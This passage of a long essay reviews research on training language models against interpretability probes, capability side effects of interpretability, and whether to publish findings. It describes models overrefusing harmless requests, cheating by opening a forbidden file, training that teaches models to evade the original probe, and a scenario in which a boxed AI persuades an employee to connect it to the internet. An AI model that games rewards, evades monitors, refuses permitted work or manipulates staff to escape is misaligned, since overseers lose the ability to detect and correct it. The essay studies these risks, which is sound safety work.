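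False claims fell by 58%, but only 10 of those 58 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims by itself. Another 35 came from inserting corrections while the model was writing, which apparently made it more careful in the rest of the answer, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. Most of the benefit therefore depended on keeping the probes running after training. With the same monitoring and corrections but no training, the original model made roughly 30% fewer false claims.

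The reward probes worked about as well on the trained model's activations as on the frozen copy's, so training had not made them obsolete. The model made about 63 checkable claims per answer both before and after training, so it had not simply become vaguer. Prasad and colleagues warn that more training might still change this.

The probes cost an estimated $3,818 to run over the first 300 training steps, while having Gemini check everything would have cost about $344,000. A saving that large gives developers a reason to train on internals whether or not doing so is good for safety.

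### Fixed probes and updated probes

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (Libon and colleagues, September 2026) tested the more dangerous version, in which the probe is applied to the model being trained, so training can change what the probe measures. The study used two models that readily comply with harmful requests, Mistral 7B and a version of Llama 3 8B without its refusals. The probe was the only source of safety training. A second penalty kept each model close to its original behaviour on ordinary requests.

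With a fixed probe, the probe's penalty fell to zero but harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on an automatic grader's scale of 0 to 1, as Mowshowitz would have predicted. The researchers then updated the probe after every change to the model, using the model's current activations, and harmfulness fell substantially.

Training with updated probes also made a reasoning model, Qwen3-14B, more honest. On a test that pressures models to contradict their own stated beliefs, its honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe and to 0.75 with a group of them. New probes fitted from scratch after training still scored 0.98 to 0.99 at detecting dishonesty, compared with 0.99 for the original model. For harmfulness, they scored 0.85 to 0.90, also close to the original model's score.

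After training, the models sometimes behaved strangely. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, Llama explained that a "bomb" can mean a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. The models refused at most 1% of harmful requests outright, and many of their answers, especially Mistral's, were garbled. The penalty specified what to avoid but not what to write instead. The honesty training didn't have this problem, and the model's answers stayed coherent and on topic.

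### Why the original probe failed

The claim in the paper's title, that training need not reduce monitorability, depends on whether monitoring means reusing the original probe or fitting a new one. Fel and colleagues at Goodfire repeated the harmfulness experiment in November 2026 and tested both. After 50 updates, the original probe's score had dropped from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64, whether or not the probe used in training had stayed fixed. After 400 updates on Mistral, the original probe scored 0.30, worse than guessing, which means it tended to rate harmful answers as safer than harmless ones. A new linear probe still scored at least 0.83. A developer who kept using the old probe would have been falsely reassured, and could have avoided this by fitting a new one.

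The probe fails because its score depends on both the text the model writes and the model's activations as it processes that text. When training backpropagates through the probe into the model, it can change both, so it can lower a harmful answer's score without changing a word of the answer. If the score is used only as a reward, backpropagation treats it as a fixed number, and training can raise the reward only by making some texts more likely than others. This removes the direct pressure on the activations, although they still shift as the weights change. When the same probe was used as a reward, the original probe's score stayed between 0.84 and 0.86.

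Goodfire's preferred version, a reward from a frozen copy, also reduced harm the most, cutting harmfulness from about 0.70 to 0.01 on both models. The penalty that ran through the probe cut it only to 0.16 and 0.19. But the models trained with the reward refused 14–20% of harmless requests in an overcaution test, compared with 2–10% under the penalty. With much longer training, their answers turned into moralising passages or repeated refusals, which still scored as harmless under the reward. This is close to Byrnes's caveat, since freezing the copy protects the probe but lets training exploit any text the probe scores well.

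In another experiment, Qwen3.5-9B had to combine a set of numbers to reach a target, and it could cheat by reading the target from a file it was told not to open. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the share of attempts in which it opened the file from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. When the researchers subtracted a probe's score from the reward, cheating nearly disappeared and honest solutions rose to 96–98%. The effect carried over to chess puzzles that the model had never trained on, where it opened a forbidden file in at most 0.4% of attempts, compared with 30% before any of this training and 99% after ordinary reinforcement learning.

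The task probably favoured this outcome. The prompt gave a range for the target, and the target was always the lowest number in it, so an honest model could learn to score as well as one that cheated. In the sales example above, honesty put the model at a disadvantage, so the pressure to fool the probe would be stronger.

Fel and colleagues also tried a penalty that leaves a concept in the model but stops its decisions from depending on it. A program that screens job applications can still register an applicant's gender, as long as the score would be the same without it. They tested the penalty on flattery in Olmo 3 7B, which becomes more likely during DPO to abandon an answer when a user objects. Fewer than 1% of the training examples looked flattering, and filtering the data barely helped. The penalty kept flattery at about its level before DPO while preserving the model's other gains.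 It may fix some faults that nobody can trace to particular examples.

The table gives the detection scores from these experiments.

| Target of the training | How the probe was used | Original probe, before | Original probe, after | New probe, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | Penalty running through the probe | 0.87 | 0.58–0.64 | 0.84–0.86 |
| Harmful answers | Reward only | 0.87 | 0.84–0.86 | – |
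| Opening the forbidden file | Penalty running through the probe | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Opening the forbidden file | Reward only | 0.98 | 0.87–0.90 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Flattery | Penalty on relying on the concept | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.00 |

### What a new probe can and can't recover

The last column is the best evidence against an absolute ban. In every row with a result for a new probe, that probe recovered most or all of what the original had lost. But there are three reasons to be careful about relying on new probes.

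Training a probe to detect misbehaviour requires labelled examples of it. These are easy to collect for toxic replies or forbidden files, which are visible in the transcript. If a model has a hidden aim that no one has detected, the developer has no examples of it and would have to construct some, hoping that they resemble the real thing.

The tests also used text that the trained models had not written. A model that has learned not to open the forbidden file produces few examples of opening it, so Fel and colleagues ran the trained models on the original model's attempts. For harmfulness, they used answers from an existing dataset. The high scores show that a trained model's activations still reflect misbehaviour in text it is given, but they are weaker evidence that the activations would reveal the model's own misbehaviour.

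Repeatedly updating the probes used in training may eventually make new probes fail too. Nanda worries more about regularly retrained probes than fixed ones for this reason, even though retraining probably makes the technique more effective. Libon and colleagues updated their probes after every step and found no such effect. But when Fel and colleagues repeatedly removed an unwanted piece of information from a tiny artificial network, the outcome depended on how often they updated the removal. With at least 20 steps between updates, a new linear probe could still find the information. With ten or fewer, it found almost nothing, although the network was still using the information and a more flexible probe could read it almost perfectly. A developer using only linear probes would have wrongly concluded that the information was gone.

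### Keeping some tools out of training

Amodei's plan to scan finished models assumes that the scan is independent of the training. Goodfire suggests preserving this independence by using different tools for training and testing. Training tools run constantly, so they have to use little compute. A pre-release test runs once, so it can use slower and more thorough methods, such as activation oracles or AI agents that investigate a model for a long time.

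This plan may fail if the tools all rely on the same assumption about how models represent concepts, because training that defeats one may then defeat the others. Goodfire acknowledges this and says any such method would need extensive testing before anyone used it on a leading model.

So far, researchers have mostly tested tools similar to the one used in training. Wehner and Fritz held two probes out of the model's training, and these scored 0.938 afterwards, or 0.994 when ten other probes had been used together to choose answers. The held-out probes had been trained on different examples, but they were the same kind of probe reading the same layer. It would be more informative to train a model against a probe and then inspect it with an activation oracle, or give it to an auditing team that didn't know what the training had targeted.

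A tool kept out of the loss still becomes part of training if the developer retrains every time it raises an alarm and releases the first model that passes. Each alarm puts much less pressure on the model to evade the tool than thousands of automatic updates would, so the tool should stay reliable for longer, but it will eventually fail.

### When the exchange is worth making

Training on internals may prevent some dangerous models and make others harder to detect. We can compare these effects using the earlier example, in which 10% of models were dangerous, half of those would cause a catastrophe, and inspection reduced the risk from 5% to 2.6%.

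Suppose the developer now trains against the internals and the inspection stops working entirely. The risk is then half the share of models that are still dangerous, so the training lowers the overall risk only if it cuts that share from 10% to below 5.2%, which means preventing more than 48% of the dangerous models. If a held-out tool still detects 30% of the remaining dangerous models, and the response again removes 80% of the risk from those, the training only has to prevent about 32%. If detection is unaffected, any prevention lowers the risk.

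Training against a probe therefore looks most worthwhile when people can recognise the misbehaviour without the probe (opening a forbidden file, for example), the model has an honest way to do well, and the probe's score affects only the reward. The developer can then measure how much misbehaviour the training prevented and fit new probes with reliable labels. These conditions held in most of the experiments, but the models had at most 32 billion weights, and Fel and colleagues stress that nobody knows whether the results extend to the largest models.

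Training against a probe looks worst when the target is a hidden aim, which is also where interpretability has the most to offer over behavioural tests. The probe stops detecting the aim whether the training removed it or only taught the model to evade the probe. Without an independent tool, the developer can't tell whether the training prevented half of the dangerous models or none of them.

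## Does understanding models make them more capable?

Interpretability research could raise the risk of catastrophe if it helps developers build powerful systems sooner, even though the researchers are trying to lower that risk. The probes that Prasad and colleagues used to reduce false claims also made it much cheaper to score a model's answers. A tool that shows why a model lies might also show why it makes mistakes in algebra.

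### Why capability gains might come first

Nate Soares supports interpretability research and considers it among the best work that many people can do in small steps. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, Soares guesses that the field was not close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities in early 2023. But Soares expects a field good enough to make a strategic difference to begin "stumbling across serious capabilities improvements before it saves us", and thinks it should start working in private before then.

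Soares is claiming that the capability gains come before the safety gains, which is a stronger claim than that the same insights help with both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers could build much better models once they understood 30% of what happens inside current ones, but that nobody could rule out a hidden aim without understanding 95%. Researchers would then have to get from 30% to 95% while the models they study kept getting stronger. If the numbers were reversed, researchers could rule out hidden aims before they knew enough to build much better models, and Soares would have much less reason to worry.

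There is fairly good reason to expect interpretability to help with capabilities before it helps with safety. A developer can improve a model by finding just one fault worth fixing, and can check the fix against the next test score. But an inspector trying to rule out hidden aims has to search the whole model, and might not learn of a missed aim until the model acts on it.

Hobbhahn and Chan (2023), in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, describe three ways the research could improve capabilities. An attempt to make a network easier to interpret might accidentally make it more capable. A discovery might inspire someone else's design. The tools might also speed up ordinary development, for example by showing whether a model has learned a concept yet, so that developers need fewer rounds of training. Hobbhahn and Chan knew of no accidental gains, but they thought that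 tools more useful for alignment would probably also be more useful for capabilities. If so, the lack of gains might only mean that the tools were still poor.

The post includes the opinion of "Lucius", who seems to be the interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq. Lucius thinks that to understand a model well enough to detect deception, people would probably need to be able to write a language model by hand, in ordinary code, that works about as well as OpenAI's early model GPT-2. Lucius expects such understanding to carry a high risk of massive capability gains, because developers found today's architectures mostly by guesswork, and these are probably far from the best that the same hardware and data allow.

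A commenter below the post, who uses a similar standard and may be the same person, places both kinds of progress on a single "tech tree", the chart in a strategy game that shows which inventions unlock which others. The commenter doubts that the theory of neural networks will divide into one branch for building powerful AI and another for choosing its aims, just as quantum mechanics did not divide neatly between reactors and bombs. The commenter also thinks that choosing the aims is harder, so anyone who solves alignment will probably have already worked out most of how to build powerful AI.

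Even if this is right, an insight that serves both purposes may help one more than the other. A developer with 100 promising ideas and time to test 20 gains little from one more, while an alignment researcher with no workable idea could gain a lot from their first. A reply in the discussion of *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a forum post about one of the architectures described below, uses this argument to dispute the assumption that an insight must help the easier task more. But far more people work on capabilities than on alignment, so more people are looking for ways to use any insight to improve capabilities.

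Stephen Casper, another contributor to Hobbhahn and Chan's post, notes that many techniques for making networks easier to interpret harm performance, and that in most existing examples the more interpretable models are less capable. But this applies more to building interpretable models than to studying the models developers already have.

### What a thin record can show

Nanda replied in the same post that interpretability had so far had fairly little impact on capabilities. Nanda expected that really understanding a system would be valuable for both safety and capabilities, but still far better on balance than most capabilities work. Nanda was concerned about direct effects, such as a discovery that immediately suggests a better design, but thought that tracking every indirect effect would paralyse the field.

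Others in the discussion added that improving models is hard and many people are already trying to do it, so someone with a different goal is unlikely to succeed by accident. This seems right as a rule of thumb, but basic science has produced some large exceptions, including the discovery of nuclear fission by physicists who were not trying to build a bomb.

The thin record of 2023 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because both sides would have predicted it. Someone who thinks interpretability is harmless would expect few capability gains from it, and so would someone who accepts the single tech tree, since on that view poor tools help with nothing. Hobbhahn and Chan add that a small number of discoveries probably account for most of the effect, so five harmless results would be little evidence that a sixth will be harmless.

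It is more useful to look at cases where someone credits interpretability with a better model and ask what would have happened without it. Researchers may cite a discovery because it gave them the idea for a design, or only because it helped them explain a design they would have tried anyway.

### Induction heads and Hungry Hungry Hippos

The case that started much of this debate began in 2022, when Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described induction heads, which let a language model continue a pattern it has seen earlier in the same text. Most language models are transformers, which rely on a mechanism called attention. Induction heads are a type of attention head, the component that carries out this mechanism. At each token, an attention head gives every earlier token a weight and copies forward information from the tokens with high weights.

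Suppose a text mentions "Ada Quill" and later contains "Ada" again. The model can complete the name in two steps:

1. A head in an early layer adds information to the activations at "Quill" that the token before it was "Ada".
2. When the model reaches the second "Ada", an induction head in a later layer gives a high weight to the token that followed "Ada" before. It copies "Quill" forward, which makes "Quill" the likely next word.

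Attention takes a lot of computation on long texts because the model compares every token with every earlier one. Doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. State space models instead keep a running summary of fixed size and update it at each token, so doubling the length only slightly more than doubles the work. But early versions were worse at language than models that use attention.

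In December 2022 Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues presented a state space architecture called H3 ("Hungry Hungry Hippos"). They first tested earlier state space models on small artificial tasks, including associative recall, in which a model is given a list of paired symbols and must output the partner of one of them. The earlier models did poorly at recalling a particular token and at comparing tokens across the text. H3 could do both because it added a part that shifts information from one token to the next and another that multiplies signals together. It came close to a transformer at predicting ordinary text, and a hybrid that kept two attention layers did slightly better than the transformer.

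*Interpretability Externalities Case Study* quotes the passage in which the H3 researchers credit the work on induction heads, which they used to sketch how a small attention model could solve associative recall. That work contributed by explaining what a rival to attention would have to do, but it did not supply the design. State space models and tests of associative recall already existed. Hobbhahn and Chan report a stronger connection, saying that two capability papers cited the induction heads work as a core motivation and that the researchers confirmed this.

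The paper on Hyena, a successor to H3, thanks "inspiring research on mechanistic understanding of Transformers" and says the work would not have been possible without it. Acknowledgements tend to be generous, though, and Hyena also built directly on H3. Interpretability probably helped these teams diagnose what was missing and so saved them some time, but someone would likely have built such models without it.

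Lawrence Chan thought the case should not change many minds. In a comment on the case study that appears to be his, he said he knew of other papers that credited interpretability with a capability gain, but of none whose gain had carried over to the best models or persisted as models grew. The comment cites the "Bitter Lesson", Rich Sutton's observation that general methods with more computing power usually beat designs that build in human ideas. The discussion lists a few exceptions, including attention itself, better ways of encoding word order, and residual connections, in which each layer adds to a list of numbers instead of replacing it.

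Chan's judgement looks less secure now. In 2023 Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced Mamba, a state space model that simplified and extended H3's design, and tested it partly on an induction task. Two commercial models, AI21's Jamba in 2024 and IBM's Granite 4.0 in 2025, combined Mamba layers with some attention layers. This line of research did therefore survive at scale, although neither model led the field. The contribution of the original work on induction heads is harder to see at each step, because Mamba's main new idea was a summary whose update rule depends on the input.

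### Attention sinks

The study of attention sinks has a closer connection to widely used models. An attention head's weights always add up to one:

weight on token *i* = e^(score of *i*) ÷ (sum of e^score over all the tokens)

This causes a problem when none of the earlier tokens is relevant, because the head still has to put its weight somewhere. In 2023 Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues found that models put much of it on the first few tokens, whatever those tokens were, and called them attention sinks. They also found that a model's output became much worse on long texts if the software dropped the first tokens to save memory. Keeping four of them, along with the most recent text, fixed this without retraining.

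That improvement came directly from examining the model's internals. It reduced the compute needed to run existing models on long streams of text, but did not let them use text that had dropped out of memory.

OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which it released openly in August 2025, have a permanent version of the remedy. Each head has an extra learned number, *b*, in the bottom half of the fraction:

weight on token *i* = e^(score of *i*) ÷ (e^*b* + sum of e^score over all the tokens)

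Suppose three earlier tokens each have a score of 0. Under the ordinary formula, each gets a third of the weight. With *b* = 3, each gets about 4%, so the head copies almost nothing forward. OpenAI's description of the models compares this design to attention sinks and to "off-by-one attention", an earlier proposal to add 1 to the bottom of the fraction. So OpenAI's engineers knew of the research, and the design addresses the problem the research identified. However, OpenAI did not publish a comparison with an otherwise identical model that lacked the extra number, so outsiders can't tell how much it helped.

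Researchers on Alibaba's Qwen models dealt with the same problem differently. They multiplied each head's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the current token:

new output = gate × old output

A gate near zero lets a head contribute almost nothing, even though its attention weights still add up to one. The researchers compared about 30 variants, in models with up to 15 billion parameters, and found that a gate in this position improved performance and made training more stable. It also cut the average share of attention going to the first token from about 47% to about 5%. Alibaba then used the gate in Qwen3-Next, released in September 2025.

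Gates are an old idea in neural networks, and the Qwen team found the best position for one by trying many. Looking at attention sinks helped them explain why the gate worked and may have helped them decide what to try, but the published work reads more like a broad search followed by an explanation. Research on attention sinks therefore probably influenced gpt-oss more than Qwen. There is no public evidence that either model would have been much weaker without that research.

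### How much counts as interpretability?

Potts (2025) argues in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that critics overlook many cases where interpretability research has improved models. The oldest example is from 2013, when Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus developed a way to visualise what each layer of an image classifier responds to. The pictures showed that the first layer mostly missed patterns of medium fineness and that its coarse sampling distorted what later layers received. Zeiler and Fergus made the layer's filters smaller and its sampling finer, and the error rate fell from about 18% to 16.5%.

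Another example is register tokens. In 2023 Timothée Darcet and colleagues noticed that some image models had a few extremely large activations at dull parts of a picture, such as a patch of sky. The models seemed to store information about the whole image there. Adding blank tokens for this purpose removed the strange activations and improved the models on tasks such as marking the outlines of objects. In both examples, the causal link is unusually clear because somebody looked inside a network, saw a specific fault and fixed it.

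Potts also counts looser work as interpretability "in a broad sense", including informal analysis that relies on intuition and experiment. For example, researchers noticed that older ways of encoding the position of each word did not extend well to long texts, and they developed better ones after studying what transformers had learned. If interpretability is defined this broadly, the claim that it has contributed to most major innovations in AI is almost true by definition, because hardly anyone improves a network without analysing it somehow.

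The scaling laws of DeepMind's Chinchilla model show where this goes too far. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 language models of various sizes on various amounts of text, and fitted a formula to the results:

loss = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*

Here *N* is the number of weights, *D* is the number of tokens in the training text, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. The formula implied that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights, then outperformed DeepMind's own Gopher, which had 280 billion and took about the same amount of computation to train.

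This large gain in capabilities came from understanding something about neural networks. But the formula uses only a model's size, its data and its final score, so the researchers didn't need to examine the internals of any of the 400 models. Chinchilla therefore provides good evidence that a better science of AI can make AI more powerful, but very little evidence about interpretability itself.

Estimates of interpretability's benefits and risks should use the same definition of the field. Someone who credits interpretability with the safety benefits of a better general science of AI should also count discoveries like the Chinchilla scaling laws among its possible side effects. Under a narrow definition, both the capability gains and the expected safety benefits are smaller.

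### Which gains have come first?

Potts, a strong advocate of interpretability, unintentionally gives some support to Soares. Potts's essay, written for a meeting that Goodfire and Anthropic organised, claims that one could list a great many cases where interpretability improved models. But on making AI safer, Potts thought in August 2025 that the field had not come close to its goal and had no "success story" to offer. When GPT-4o began to flatter its users to an extreme degree, people noticed this from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it with better training and a new system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model). As far as the public knows, nobody found the cause inside the network.

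A commenter on the H3 case study had made a similar complaint. People who dispute the worry about capabilities point out that interpretability has produced few lasting capability gains. The commenter thought it had produced just as few gains for alignment, and that more and better papers used it for capabilities. Others replied with alignment examples, such as adding a direction to a model's activations to make its answers more truthful. The commenter concluded that researchers should study narrower targets, especially what models value, because broad research on how transformers work finds whatever is easiest to find, and most of that would probably help capabilities. Someone objected that only broad research is likely to reveal dangers nobody thought to look for.

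The balance has shifted toward safety since Potts wrote. Anthropic used steering to check whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved well only in tests, and Goodfire traced harmful compliance in Olmo models to particular training examples. Ai2 says Goodfire's fixes kept the models' broader capability gains, so in that case the safety work neither reduced performance much nor improved it. The record so far fits a mild version of Soares's prediction, in which small capability gains came somewhat before useful safety tools. Soares would probably not call any of those gains serious.

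The public record may also be incomplete. Leading companies rarely publish the architectures or training methods of their best models. If an interpretability team had made one of these models much cheaper to train in 2026, outsiders might never find out. The public cases come mostly from universities and from companies that release their models openly, and the best-documented ones are from 2025 or earlier.

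The clearest public signs from 2026 that understanding models can make them more capable concern training more than architecture. In February, Goodfire argued that its plan to use interpretability during training would make models easier to align and help them learn faster. When a model practises a task, it usually gets one number, or a verdict on which of two answers was better. An expert's written comment contains much more information, but ordinary training can't use most of it. If researchers could connect the words in the comment to particular parts of the network, they could change only those parts, and the model might then need far fewer examples.

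Goodfire presents this as an advantage of the approach and expects a "dramatically better return to scale", meaning more improvement from the same increase in computing power. It compares the change to the move from selective breeding to genetic engineering. This is close to the single tech tree idea, except that Goodfire welcomes the overlap. So far, though, the advantage is mostly a forecast from a company that sells the technology. Goodfire reported that its existing methods could shape only relatively simple behaviours, and that one of their effects was to speed up how models generalise from examples.

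### AI systems that study themselves

A comment under Soares's essay raises a more extreme possibility. People would like to ask a model why it did something and get a reliable answer, without having to analyse the network themselves. One way is to have the AI analyse its own workings. But an AI that can do this may also be able to improve itself, and the improved version might be even better at finding improvements. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement.

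In this loop, a model might examine a copy of itself to find out why the copy fails at some task. It would then change the copy's weights, training data or architecture, and train and test the new version. If the new version were better, it would take over the research. Interpretability would help mainly with finding out why the copy fails. An AI could also improve its successors by trial and error, as people mostly have, so the question is how much interpretability would speed up the loop.

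The danger from self-interpretation depends less on how quickly an AI can inspect a network than on whether it can use what it finds to skip experiments. Suppose, for illustration, that diagnosis takes 10% of AI research time, training and testing take 80%, and everything else takes 10%. If self-interpretation made diagnosis instant and changed nothing else, research would be only about 1.1 times as fast, because the experiments would still take as long as before. If diagnosis instead took as long as it does now but became good enough to make half the experiments unnecessary, research would take 60% as long, making it about 1.7 times as fast.

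AI systems have helped to interpret other AI systems since at least May 2023, when OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2. GPT-4 read passages on which a neuron was active and wrote a short explanation. It then used only the explanation to predict the neuron's activity on other text, and the researchers scored the explanation by how closely the predictions matched the actual activity. Just over 1,000 of about 307,000 neurons scored at least 0.8 out of a perfect 1. A forum essay titled *AGI-Automated Interpretability is Suicide* was published within days.

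Interpretability research has since become much more automated. AI models now routinely name SAE features, activation oracles answer questions about activations, and Anthropic's auditing agents can sometimes find a planted objective. Goodfire expects agents that do interpretability research to become very strong, and wants to use them to learn science from specialised models, such as those that predict protein shapes.

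In all of these examples, an AI diagnoses something and a person decides what to do about it. None of the experiments had a model use what it learned about its own internals to build a better successor. No one has publicly tested this step, the most important in the loop, although AI agents already help with all the others.

Automated interpretability might even lower the risk as long as people remain involved. A large model has far too many neurons for people to inspect one at a time, so they need AI to help them check it. The explanations this produces become more dangerous if developers pass them straight to a system that redesigns the model, because the people who were supposed to understand it are no longer involved. One commenter on the 2023 essay made this distinction. Another replied that keeping people involved would not fully solve the problem, because the AI might improve itself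 extremely fast, and wanted the law to forbid laboratories from having powerful AI systems examine themselves.

Goodfire denies that it is trying to create superintelligence through recursive self-improvement, and says its scientific goals don't require a general superintelligence. There is no particular reason to doubt this, but a laboratory with different goals could want the same tools.

### Who wants interpretability, and what for?

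Rising costs are one reason to expect demand from such laboratories. Developers have made much of their progress by adjusting architectures and seeing what happens. This gets more expensive as models grow, according to another comment under Soares's essay. The comment draws on a conversation with Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where the essay appeared. If a single experiment costs millions of dollars, it is worth paying a team to work out beforehand which change is likely to help. Interpretability could then become more attractive to capabilities researchers even if the tools did not improve.

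*A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* (2024) suggests that this kind of demand already explains much of the field's growth. It compares interpretability to the space race, which took 4.4% of the US federal budget at its peak. The essay links that spending to the technology's military value, since landing a rocket on a chosen part of the Moon requires much the same technology as landing one on a Soviet city. The scientists could tell themselves that they were working on a great scientific project. The essay suggests that interpretability researchers may similarly believe they are saving the world while they build tools that companies will use to find inefficiencies in their models.

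The analogy offers a possible explanation for the funding but doesn't show that it is true. Companies might also support interpretability because their employees care about safety, because it attracts good researchers, or because it is easier for them to judge than more philosophical alignment work. Commenters suggested that it also prepares people for ordinary jobs in machine learning. The author later accepted some of these as further reasons for the field's dominance but mostly stood by the main claim. The essay's technical evidence is a sentence from the Hyena team, who say they used interpretability benchmarks to evaluate their design. This is one of the few cases that everyone else also relies on.

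Events in 2026 gave a better idea of what interpretability is worth to a leading developer. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported in November that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and other OpenAI leaders spoke with Goodfire several times that summer, while their staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's models had caused security breaches inside and outside OpenAI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, relays the report that Goodfire turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable in other ways.

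A price above $5 billion suggests that OpenAI expected a great deal from Goodfire, but it doesn't show what OpenAI wanted. The talks took place while OpenAI was investigating incidents that had embarrassed it, which suggests an interest in safety and security. But a company that wants to know why its model broke into a computer system may also want to know why the model gets stuck on a long task. The price would have covered Goodfire's staff and future customers as well as its methods. Anthropic is an investor in Goodfire, so OpenAI might also have gained an advantage over a rival.

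The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* adds that Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, whose October essay argued that individual neurons are far easier to understand than most researchers thought. If that is right, it would help anyone trying to find a hidden aim in a network or make the network more efficient, and Altman's interest is consistent with either purpose.

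The two companies did end up working together. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Apollo will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers, and METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Both are checking OpenAI's work at least partly on behalf of people outside the company.

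Goodfire's researchers, by contrast, will use their company's platform to analyse the models' internals, and OpenAI describes the main objective as "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment". The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who are supposed to use them to improve safety, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, but is glad that OpenAI is getting more help with interpretability.

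The announcement shows that a leading developer now wants to use interpretability in training its models, which was hard to find evidence of in 2023. None of this proves that interpretability has made OpenAI's models more capable. The announcement came less than three weeks ago, and neither company has reported a result. OpenAI's stated purpose is safety, but people who debug a training run will also find faults that only make the model weaker, and OpenAI has strong commercial reasons to fix those too.

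## Who else can use the findings, and should they be published?

Much interpretability research is public, so anyone can use it, including people who want to misuse a model and companies that want a stronger one. Researchers who discover something important therefore have to decide who should see it.

### How other people could misuse the research

Attackers could use the research to weaken a model's safeguards.

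Steering can do harm even when it works as intended. A government could steer a widely used model to leave out facts the government dislikes or to write more consistent propaganda. Barez and colleagues note that methods for correcting a false fact in a model can insert one just as easily. A company could also steer a model for its own benefit. Anthropic's short-lived plan to make Claude Fable 5 worse at frontier AI development without telling users suggests developers will at least consider steering in secret.

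In the worst case, a small group uses obedient AI systems to watch and control everyone else, and stays in power indefinitely. That would be an existential catastrophe, and better steering wouldn't prevent it, since the AI would be doing what its controllers wanted.

Interpretability probably adds little to this danger for now. Whoever runs a model can already change it with prompts and training, which usually work better than activation steering. Interpretability tools might also help outsiders notice steering, at least in models whose weights they can get. If researchers kept these tools private, a government with its own model could still steer it, and outsiders would find that harder to detect.

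Interpretability could also make a dangerous AI more persuasive. Suppose a developer keeps an AI off the internet, and the AI promises an employee a cure for a relative's disease in exchange for a connection. The employee thinks there is only a 5% chance that the promise is sincere. Then a probe rates it as honest, which it does for 90% of sincere statements and 10% of lies. The chance that the promise is sincere rises to

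(0.05 × 0.9) ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 32%

That might be enough to persuade the employee. If the AI has learned to fool the probe, the assurance is false. But the promise could also be true, and the AI could do something terrible with its connection after providing the cure. So this danger exists even if the tool works perfectly. It also grows as people trust interpretability more, because an employee would believe a famous, well-tested tool more readily than one the AI had supplied. The same trust would help a well-meaning AI warn people about a real threat, so it isn't obvious that less credible AI would be safer overall.

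### Weighing a result before publishing it

Hobbhahn and Chan don't think one rule can cover every result. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, they propose asking how much a result would help alignment compared with capabilities, then choosing its audience accordingly. They list four options, from the smallest audience to the largest:

- a private document for a few people whom the researcher trusts to keep it confidential
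- a post on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, which are public but have an unusually high share of readers who care about alignment
- a preprint, which academics generally expect before they take a result seriously
- a paper at a major machine learning conference, which brings the most prestige and the most varied readers.

Under Hobbhahn and Chan's proposal, results that could greatly advance capabilities would first go into a private document, while those with little such potential could go straight to a wide audience. They advise caution in doubtful cases because nobody can take back an idea once it is on the internet. They think general insights into how networks work carry the most risk, since these could lead to new architectures or training methods. Probes and other detection tools seem safer, and another example of a familiar kind of finding carries very little risk. Hobbhahn and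 Chan tell newcomers not to worry much about a first project.

Some of Nanda's early work is an easy case for wide publication under the framework. Nanda studied a tiny network that had learned to add numbers that wrap around, like the hours on a clock, and worked out its method. Other researchers could learn from the analysis, and Nanda would be "pretty surprised" if it directly helped capabilities. A Twitter thread about the work went viral, so it reached more people than a forum post normally would. Researchers therefore can't fully control their audience, even when they choose it carefully.

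A commenter asked about a much harder case, a tool that explains every part of any network in plain terms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that releasing it to everyone would advance alignment by 12 months and capabilities by 9. If a trusted group kept it private, only 20% of the capability gain would leak, but alignment researchers outside the group couldn't use it.

| Who gets the tool | Alignment gain (months) | Capability gain (months) | Difference (months) |
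|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| A trusted group that can achieve 60% of the alignment gain | 7.2 | 1.8 | 5.4 |
| A trusted group that can achieve 30% of the alignment gain | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

On these numbers, secrecy is better if the group can achieve more than 40% of the alignment gain by itself. The calculation is crude, because a month of alignment progress may not cancel out a month of capability progress. It also depends on inputs that nobody can measure beforehand. The commenter who described the single tech tree expects that people would often learn only years after publication which effect was larger.

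Another commenter thought the case was unclear but not very important. The main reason to publish interpretability research is to speed up further research, and a tool that explained everything would leave little research to do. But developers would still need the tool to inspect their own models, and the least careful ones are the least likely to be in a trusted group.

Anthropic faced a modest version of this decision with natural language autoencoders, the tools it later used to investigate the break-ins. One copy of a model learns to describe an activation list in words, and another learns to rebuild the list from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that let the second copy rebuild the list accurately. The tools were clearly useful for safety. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditors who had them, but not the training data, found a model's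 planted motivation in 12–15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for auditors with other interpretability tools. The tools were also useful for ordinary commercial work. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and they helped researchers find the training data responsible.

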